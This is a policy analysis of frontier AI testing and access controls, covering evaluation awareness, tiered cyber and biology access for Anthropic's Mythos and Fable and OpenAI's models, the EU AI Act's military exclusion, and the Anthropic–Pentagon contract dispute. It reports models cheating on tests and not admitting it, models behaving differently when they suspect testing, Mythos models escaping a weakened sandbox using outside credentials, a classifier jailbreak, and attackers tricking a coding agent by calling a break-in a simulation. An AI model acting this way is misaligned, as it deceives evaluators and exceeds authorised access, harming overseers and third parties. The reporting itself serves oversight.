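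Redwood Research argues that a clean result counts as evidence only if the test would reliably have caught a misaligned model. Suppose evaluators initially put the chance that a model is misaligned at 10%, and the test never raises false alarms. If the test catches 90% of misaligned models, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If it catches only 20% because models can tell they are being tested, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%.

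### What tests can still establish

A test that finds a dangerous ability is easier to trust than one that finds none. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation. The main exception is cheating, because a model may appear to solve a hard problem when it has exploited a fault in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore need to examine what a model did as well as its score.

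OpenAI's replay of staff tasks provides some evidence that realistic tests remain informative about behaviour. OpenAI showed another model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated Astra record 42.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if the two had been indistinguishable. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% for the full set. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement, although unstated awareness might.

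Past incidents can also make tests more useful. AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had carried out against real software projects, and found the same kind of behaviour in Astra before the public release. AISI warned that this method does not find new kinds of failure.

### Rules on realistic tests and retesting

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk to use state-of-the-art methods. The Code of Practice requires signatories to test a model with the tools and software it is expected to have in use, match the skill of likely attackers at drawing out its abilities, and minimise the risk that it deceives evaluators. They must also keep monitoring the model after release, and update its Model Report if new evidence seriously undermines their reasons for accepting its risks. They must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least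 every six months. The Code doesn't set a minimum number of test runs or a maximum level of evaluation awareness.

The California and New York laws do not specify how realistic a developer's tests for catastrophic risk must be. They also do not require a new transparency report when a new jailbreak or more powerful tools make an unchanged model more dangerous, though the developer may have committed in its own framework to retest the model.

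Company policies provide some regular checks. Anthropic can use its regular Risk Reports to reconsider models already on sale, but thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change its policy at any time.

Important evidence can also arrive after a release decision. When OpenAI began Astra's general release, it had AISI's earlier results, but AISI was still investigating how the simulation affected the model's behaviour. On 9 September OpenAI revised its system card to stress that a test without failures does not establish that a model is reliable. AISI published the 29.2% result on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began using Astra.

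## One model offered with different safeguards to different users

Some customers use AI models with few of the usual safeguards against hacking, much as AISI did when it tested Astra. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given vetted users access to cyber capabilities that they block or withhold from everyone else. Both companies have similar arrangements for biology.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

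Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only members of a new security programme could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

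The model soon found serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers have fixed both. By June about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The total doesn't measure how many of the flaws the partners had fixed, or how many an older model would also have found.

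### Why a filter can't tell defenders from attackers

Epoch AI, a research group, separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender can often find the flaw and then write a fix, so finding flaws looks like the safer skill. But a known flaw can quickly lead to an attack. Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real or to check that their protections work.

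Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5, the public model it released in June, into four categories. It prohibits help with ransomware, other malware and the destruction of data, because attackers gain far more from these than defenders do. "High-risk dual use" includes exploit development, penetration testing (an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses) and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Benign work, such as debugging and installing patches, is supposed to go through. The request itself does not establish who is doing the work or under what authorisation, which is what Anthropic says separates a legitimate penetration test from a crime.

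Suppose 100,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in some code, and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else will stop 95 attackers and 4,995 legitimate users. If an attacker and a maintainer send the same request, the filter has to block both or neither.

Asking users to state their purpose gives little protection, because attackers can lie. In August hackers told the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was a simulation and used it to attack seven companies, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). A developer that wants to help penetration testers without helping attackers therefore needs to find out who its users are before they make any requests.

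### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which anyone could use, and as Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing members. The two differ in their classifiers. When the classifiers detect a Fable request about hacking, almost any request about biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions never involved the older model, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. In Anthropic's cyber tests the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on attack tasks, but the tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.

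Mythos 5 still had limits, because Anthropic lifted safeguards only in the field each group worked in. Glasswing members got the model without its cyber safeguards. Biologists were to get it with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. A bank's security team doesn't need help with biological viruses, so keeping the other safeguards reduces the harm a dishonest or careless user could do and barely hinders honest ones.

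Anthropic also began keeping all prompts and responses on models of this class for 30 days, including those of business customers, so it could spot attacks spread over many requests that might each look innocent. The company says that it does not train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it.

### Why Fable 5 was suspended

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users' access to both models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

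According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same work, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had only reached its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The public account of the bypass is largely Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in calling it minor.

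Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention any change for Fable. Fable returned on 1 July. The government therefore approved the version without cyber safeguards for a few known American organisations before it allowed the filtered version back to the public, which suggests that officials had more confidence in vetting than in filters.

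After the suspension, Anthropic and several Glasswing partners began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. Scores run from 0 to 4 and depend on how much a technique adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes a real attack and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

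This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it works less well as a measure of danger because the baseline rises whenever any developer releases a stronger model. If several companies' models could all write the same dangerous exploit, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low, even though attackers would be better off than before.

### Later versions of Fable and Mythos

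Users complained about the false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly for this reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, could search source code for flaws but still could not write exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that this and other changes made the cyber safeguards intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding product. Requests for penetration testing or for finding flaws in compiled programs, whose source code the user often doesn't have, still went to an older model.

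Mythos 5.1 was again the same model with looser safeguards. At launch, only a set of US organisations could use it, but Anthropic said it was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

Version 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks it removed had never protected anyone. The change from 5 to 5.1 differed because Anthropic also permitted a skill it had previously restricted.

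### How Anthropic vets security users

Anthropic opened Mythos to ordinary applicants in October through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which also covers its recent Opus and Sonnet models. Glasswing members moved to the top tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
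| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company devices, outbound network controls and background checks | Also single sign-on and malware protection on devices |
| Time to review | Target of two days | Target of two weeks, currently longer | No target; the US government takes part |

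Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, while companies supply a registration number. A penetration-testing firm must also show an accreditation, recent credit for a published vulnerability or similar evidence, and an in-house testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks establish that an applicant does security work but not what it will do later, so the programme also bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference.

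Members may use the programme only for their own security work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. Under an approved managed service, customers receive the finished work but do not prompt the model or see its raw output. Without this rule, an approved firm could resell access to people Anthropic had not checked.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It needs records to detect such activity, so the programme normally requires members to let Anthropic keep their data. Organisations that already have an exemption can avoid this for internal use. Anthropic is also developing a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud, where automated checks still run but the customer does any human review by default. Companies with confidential code have good reason to want this,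 but it would work less well if the customer's own staff were violating the policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and cyber models

OpenAI had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Astra. On 30 April the company limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders, according to the security site AppSec Santa (2026).

OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical but still gave the public a version with strong refusals, reserving the advanced cyber skills for testers and for defenders in Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's own tests, about one in twelve attempts to talk the public version into giving forbidden cyber help succeeded, and an attacker can keep trying unless monitoring catches them. Refusals alone are therefore a weak reason to treat the public version as lacking those skills. OpenAI also uses classifiers.

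OpenAI instead built GPT-6 Cyber as a separate, specialised model for vetted customers. Anthropic's approach requires testing and maintaining only one model. A specialised model may be better at the job, and stealing a public user's account would not help a thief gain access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives Mythos 76.3% on a cyber test and GPT-6 Cyber 61%, but according to a note, each company's score is based on different tasks, so it is hard to tell which restricted model is stronger.

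### Access for biologists

Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into patients' cells. The model outperformed specialised models without any training for the task. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Biology also leaves less room for error, because a software company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast.

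Fable 5 launched with a block on most biology and chemistry. According to Anthropic, waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. By September the filter stopped 85% fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, but research and development requests still went to an Opus model. Professionals can apply to use Mythos with safeguards designed for research through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

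OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service for the life sciences. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers, and says it considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls, among other things. Checking the institution makes particular sense in biology, where harm usually requires a laboratory as well as information.

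There is some evidence that people try to get round such checks. In September Anthropic cut off researchers whose work it thought might relate to biological weapons, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* in Tom's Guide. The researchers had hidden their purpose, and one had also used an automatically generated account and American servers that hid the user's location. Anthropic also found requests arriving through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to both military and civilian institutions. Individual requests looked legitimate, and Anthropic detected the problem from their pattern. The case supports keeping records and having rules against passing access on to people the developer has not vetted.

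### How the law treats a limited release

California's SB 53 was in force when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners. Even one outside user can make a release a deployment under that law, so only the exception for development and evaluation could have covered Glasswing. The release was very probably a deployment that required Anthropic to publish a transparency report, because the partners' main purpose was to secure their software, even though Anthropic called the programme a research preview and expected to learn from it. Anthropic did publish a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it was not offering commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The result should be the same under New York's law once it takes effect.

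Under the EU's AI Act, supplying the model to even one European partner would place it on the market, and the usage credits would not change that. Mythos 5.1 is a harder case because it went only to American organisations at launch. However, Anthropic sold the same underlying model worldwide as Fable 5.1, so it would be difficult to argue that Mythos 5.1 was not on the European market.

A limited release therefore brings much the same duties as a public one. The laws don't specify which users a developer should give access to. California and New York require developers to report restrictions on a model's use but not to impose any. A company could in principle publish its report and sell an unfiltered hacking model to anyone, as long as its own safety framework and other laws allow it.

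The June export order restricted access by users' nationality. Read literally, it barred foreign engineers who maintained software that Americans rely on, but did not restrict American criminals. Anthropic has since asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent process for government involvement in releases.

### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, with AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the best tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that Glasswing began with a few major technology companies. Some had commercial ties to Anthropic, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their clouds. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, compete with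 security firms that had no access.

Anthropic had a practical reason to begin there, because a fix in a major operating system or browser protects everyone who installs it. It had also noted that other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders had limited time. These reasons justify a short list better in April than in November, because by November individuals could apply to the lowest tier and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. For now, the US government is involved in the most sensitive decisions, which reduces Anthropic's discretion but may not reassure organizations outside the US, such as a power company in Brazil.

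### Stolen accounts and models that exceed their limits

A thief who took over a verified account would get the model's hacking skills without the public safeguards. Weekly key changes limit how long a stolen key works, and caps on the number of users leave fewer accounts to steal. Anthropic has also said it pays outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials. But applicants only have to attest that they have most of the required controls, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July showed how useful a few exposed credentials can be.

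Vetting users also does not control how the model itself behaves. An honest penetration tester with permission to attack one company could still end up with an agent that attacks another. Help Net Security reports that when Anthropic tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rates should be lower in ordinary work, because most of these tasks could be solved only by escaping. The improvement is large, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

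### What defenders outside the programmes lose

A defender without access can still use the public models, and the models differ less than one might expect from their names. In a test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mediasat cites a footnote in which Anthropic calls the two roughly equal on its other evaluations, although in the company's own table Mythos leads on a second cyber test by 76.3% to 67.6%. The main disadvantage for a defender without access is therefore the safeguards, which stop the public version of either model from doing some of the defender's work.

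Business customers outside the verification programme can have Mythos scan their code without prompting it freely. They use a product called Claude Security, which suggests patches for a person to review. Code scanning helps a company that writes software more than a small hospital that buys all its programs from others. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security.

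The hospital depends on its suppliers' fixes, and the evidence of benefit there is encouraging. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser, and that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled 5.1's results at finding flaws. His account suggests that the easy flaws are running out, which makes it more informative than a total of flaws found. But a fix protects the hospital only after somebody installs it, and attackers can study the same patch to find the flaw in the old version. Anthropic's 31-minute Windows exploit suggests that a hospital may have very little time to install a fix before an attack.

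## The EU AI Act's exclusion of military and national security use

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by soldiers, intelligence officers or private contractors. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI vet users to decide who gets a less restricted model.

### The meaning of "exclusively"

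Article 2 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as companies or authorities market them, put them into service or use them "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies whether or not a civilian product has been modified for an army.

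The word "exclusively" means that a company can't exempt a product just because an army has bought it. If the company also markets the product to the police, the Act covers it. The words "in so far" mean that the Act can cover one use of a system but not another, so a regulator has to look at each use separately.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, confirm that the exclusion depends on the purpose of the use, not on who is acting. The Act does not cover a private firm that gathers intelligence for a national agency, but it does cover the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex.

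The Act doesn't define "military purposes". In 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties group, asked in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* whether facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would count as military. Recital 24 of the final text lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system under the Act, presumably even if soldiers operate it, but does not mention peacekeeping.

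### Drone software for soldiers and border police

Suppose a company makes software that finds people in video from drones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* covers three ways it might sell the product.

If a company sells drone software only to an army, the Act does not apply, so the company has no duty under it to manage the software's risks, document its training data or design it for human oversight. A contractor that flies the drones for the army is also exempt.

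If border police later borrow the software, even for a week, the Act applies to their use. The recital makes the police responsible for ensuring that the system complies, and the Commission expects them to check this before they use it. Detecting people for border control is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can take on the provider's duties. The police might then need records of training data that the company never had to keep or that the army has classified. The Digital Omnibus postponed most of these duties until December 2027, but the Act's bans on certain practices already apply.

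If the company offers the software to both the police and the army from the start, the product falls under the Act and the company must make it comply. The police would have to follow the Act's rules for users of high-risk systems, but the army's own use would remain exempt. The company could also develop a separate version for the army alone, which would stay outside the Act even if the two versions shared most of their code.

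### A general-purpose model in a defence ministry

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. The omission may matter because Article 2(1)(a), quoted in INNOQ's *Article 2*, lists systems and models separately, and the Act's research exclusions name both. Read literally, the Act's duties for general-purpose models still apply when a company supplies such a model to a defence ministry in the Union.

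That reading causes little difficulty for a model already on sale in Europe. The company took on those duties when it placed the model on the market, and selling it to a ministry does not remove them. The ministry benefits from the documentation, testing and security that the Act requires. If the ministry builds the model into a targeting system, that system is exempt, so any limits on its use must come from other law or from the supplier's contract. Anthropic and the Pentagon are in dispute over such contractual limits in the United States.

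It is harder to decide whether the exclusion covers a model built only for the ministry. Selling the model would be a supply in the course of a commercial activity, so on a literal reading the duties would apply in full, and the AI Office could ask to examine a secret model. The company would reply that the opening words of Article 2(3) protect national powers over security without mentioning systems or models. It would also be odd to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model that performs most of its functions.

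The exclusion's failure to mention general-purpose models looks like an oversight, because its basic wording dates from 2021, before legislators added the chapter on those models. A court would therefore have good reason to exempt a model made solely for national security work, but no similar reason to exempt a commercial model because one of its customers is a ministry.

### How national security entered the exclusion

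The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member state governments, extended the exclusion to national security in a compromise text later that year.

France pushed hardest for the exclusion. At a meeting of ambassadors on 18 November 2022, its representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025). Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the French position.

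Henning's *The Member States’ Wish List* published a text that the Council proposed in December 2023, at the end of the negotiations. That text excluded systems used exclusively for "military or defence purposes" and dealt with national security only in a separate sentence about states' powers. The adopted Act mentions national security in both the exclusion and the sentence about states' powers. This helped the governments, because an outright exclusion leaves much less room to argue that EU law still applies to a particular system than a sentence preserving their powers does.

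### The case for the exclusion

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 cites this rule to justify all three exclusions: military, defence and national security. It adds that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

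Leaving AI products sold to armies out of the Act altogether was partly a political choice. In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, Cheverton (2025) writes that the Act could never apply directly to military uses because the EU has no authority over them. This is largely right about how armies fight, but the EU does regulate some of the defence trade. For example, a 2009 directive sets rules for how governments buy defence equipment. The EU might therefore have been able to set some requirements for AI products sold to armies, with exceptions for essential security interests.

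The argument from international law is strongest for weapons. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) defends the exclusion by arguing that rules on lethal autonomous weapons should be international, not regional. A rule that applied only in Europe would restrict European armies but not their opponents. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether new weapons are lawful. But the laws of war barely cover an intelligence service that watches its own citizens in peacetime, and the recital does not use the international law argument for national security.

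Defence systems are also subject to procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory", according to Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, cited in Besliu's *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (2026). That is plausible, because an army has its own reasons to reject equipment that fails. But governments often regulate military AI through unpublished documents, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) proposes a separate European framework for military AI, guided by the Act's risk categories.

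### Telling national security from public security

Critics argue that nobody can reliably separate national security, which the Act excludes, from the public security work of the police, which it covers. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that national security includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures or directly threaten its population. It has since ruled that road safety and the administration of justice do not fall under national security.

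The definition is hard to apply in advance. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) shows that EU law defines public security by much the same interests and threats as national security. The Court distinguishes a threat to national security from the general risk of crime and disorder by its seriousness and specific circumstances. A judge can apply that test to a known bomb plot, but a developer selling software doesn't yet know what threat its customer will face. ECNL argues that developers will not distinguish between a system for investigating organised drug crime and one for investigating a bomb threat.

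This criticism is right about the overlap, but the word "exclusively" removes much of the developer's uncertainty. If the company sells the software for both kinds of investigation, the product falls under the Act. The agency still faces uncertainty, because it has to decide whether each use is exempt.

### Who decides what a use is for

*The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by the European digital rights network EDRi and written by its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan, warns that authorities could cite national security to put a protest under AI surveillance. Article 2(3) does not require an authority to give reasons, notify a regulator or get approval before it relies on the exclusion. An authority could therefore falsely claim the exclusion in secret, and the people under surveillance might never know they had something to challenge.

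The EU Court of Justice held in *La Quadrature du Net* that invoking national security does not by itself exempt a government from EU law. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act's exclusion contradicts this ruling, because the Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, while the Act also exempts private companies.

That conflict is less certain than she suggests. The Court was interpreting an older privacy law that imposed duties on telecoms companies. Legislators can leave an activity out of a new law even where the treaties would let them regulate it. A court seems less likely to strike down the exclusion than to use the ruling to interpret "exclusively" strictly and ask whether a protest really threatened the state.

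Other laws limit what an agency can do. EU data protection law still applies when a security service uses personal data that private companies collected, and the European Convention on Human Rights binds every member state. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expects the Act's exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replied that oversight usually begins after a violation and that the people affected often have no power to complain, an objection that is especially strong for secret surveillance.

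There is little documented use of the exclusion. ECNL cites Pegasus, spyware nominally intended only for national security, which governments allegedly abused and also used for law enforcement. The case shows how unreliable a national security label can be, but it predates the Act. In 2025 Hungary criminalised participation in Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, but it had not invoked the exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*. ECNL and two other groups urged the Commission to act against Hungary for breaking the Act. About a year after the Act's bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of them. Hungary is therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of a loophole. The shortage of other cases is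 not very reassuring, because agencies would not normally publicise them.

### Military systems in civilian use

Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the line between civilian and military AI is becoming "increasingly blurred". The Act's articles don't use the term "dual-use", but Recital 24 deals directly with products that have both civilian and military purposes, and the Commission's guidelines call them "dual use", so Lingevičius's claim that the Act does not explicitly address such systems is too strong. He also asks which military systems people may repurpose, and for which civilian fields. The Act has no special list of permitted systems or fields, so a former military system may enter any field where it meets the ordinary rules.

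A more serious problem is verifying that a repurposed military system meets the Act's requirements. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that systems developed under military conditions may fail EU standards when repurposed, and that their training data may be classified or collected without consent. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi argues that a check at the point of civilian use comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. The border police in the drone example would face this difficulty. A strict regulator could reject any system without adequate records, but only companies that expected civilian sales would have a reason to keep them from the start.

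The documented examples show a risk of military AI moving into civilian use more than a pattern of it. The European Defence Fund supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings with little data, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. HENSOLDT, which takes part in FaRADAI, says that nobody has used its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. INDRA, which leads EU-GUARDIAN, aims its IndraMind product at both defence and civil infrastructure, so the Act should cover it as a mixed-purpose system. Besliu also describes how Israeli military intelligence used facial recognition from the company Corsight, but there the technology went from a private company to an army, outside the EU. The larger gap is in oversight, since no single EU institution has the authority to track what happens to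 systems from the fund's projects after the projects end.

The EU's dual-use export regulation, Regulation 2021/821, does not fill that gap. It controls dual-use goods, software and technology when they leave the EU, including software sent electronically. Exporters need a licence for items on a common list. They may also need one for unlisted items that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, serve a military use in a country under an arms embargo or, in the case of surveillance tools, help a government repress its people. A company that sells software to its own country's army or intelligence service is not exporting it, so these controls do not apply. Even when a company does need an export licence, the licence does not require the tests and documentation that the AI Act does.

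### What civilian rules mean for armed forces

Cheverton, whose paper was sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, warns defence officials that civilian regulation will affect them even if military AI is excluded from it. Rules on general-purpose models can change which models a ministry can buy. Restrictions on police AI could make similar intelligence tools more expensive, because fewer customers would share the cost of developing them. Privacy and copyright laws could limit the data available for training. Even a register that left out military tools could help an adversary if it listed the commercial models they are built on.

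Cheverton's initial assessment presents these as possible effects and does not measure their costs. Some of the same rules could also give a ministry a better-tested model. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that a separate product for national security would be profitable, since a company selling to both markets would have to develop two versions. Some armies may therefore buy products that comply with the Act even though their own use is exempt. Cheverton recommends aligning military technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible, mainly to reduce costs and help systems work together. Alignment would also make it easier for border police who borrowed a military drone system to check whether it was fit for civilian use.

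## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

An American company that sells an AI model to the armed forces limits how they use it mainly through its contract and usage policy. California's SB 53 leaves out risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence. The remaining limits come from general law and the Defense Department's own directives. In March 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two contractual limits. Two federal courts have since ruled on the declaration, with opposite results.

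### The original contract

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract in June 2024 to use Claude in classified work, including intelligence analysis and combat operations. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 and kept basically the same restrictions. Ball worked for the administration at the time but had no part in the negotiations.

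Much of the public record comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers had. By January 2026 the policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms did not worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and their July 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million.

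Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two prohibitions. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not access the scores. If an agency had used Claude to monitor Americans on a large scale, the company would probably have learned about it only from an official, a contractor or the press.

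### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

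Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for restricting Claude's use in surveillance and in weapons. He wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could do.

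On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic would then have contradicted department-wide policy. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

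### The designation

President Trump posted an order on 27 February for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth followed with a post that barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as writing advertisements.

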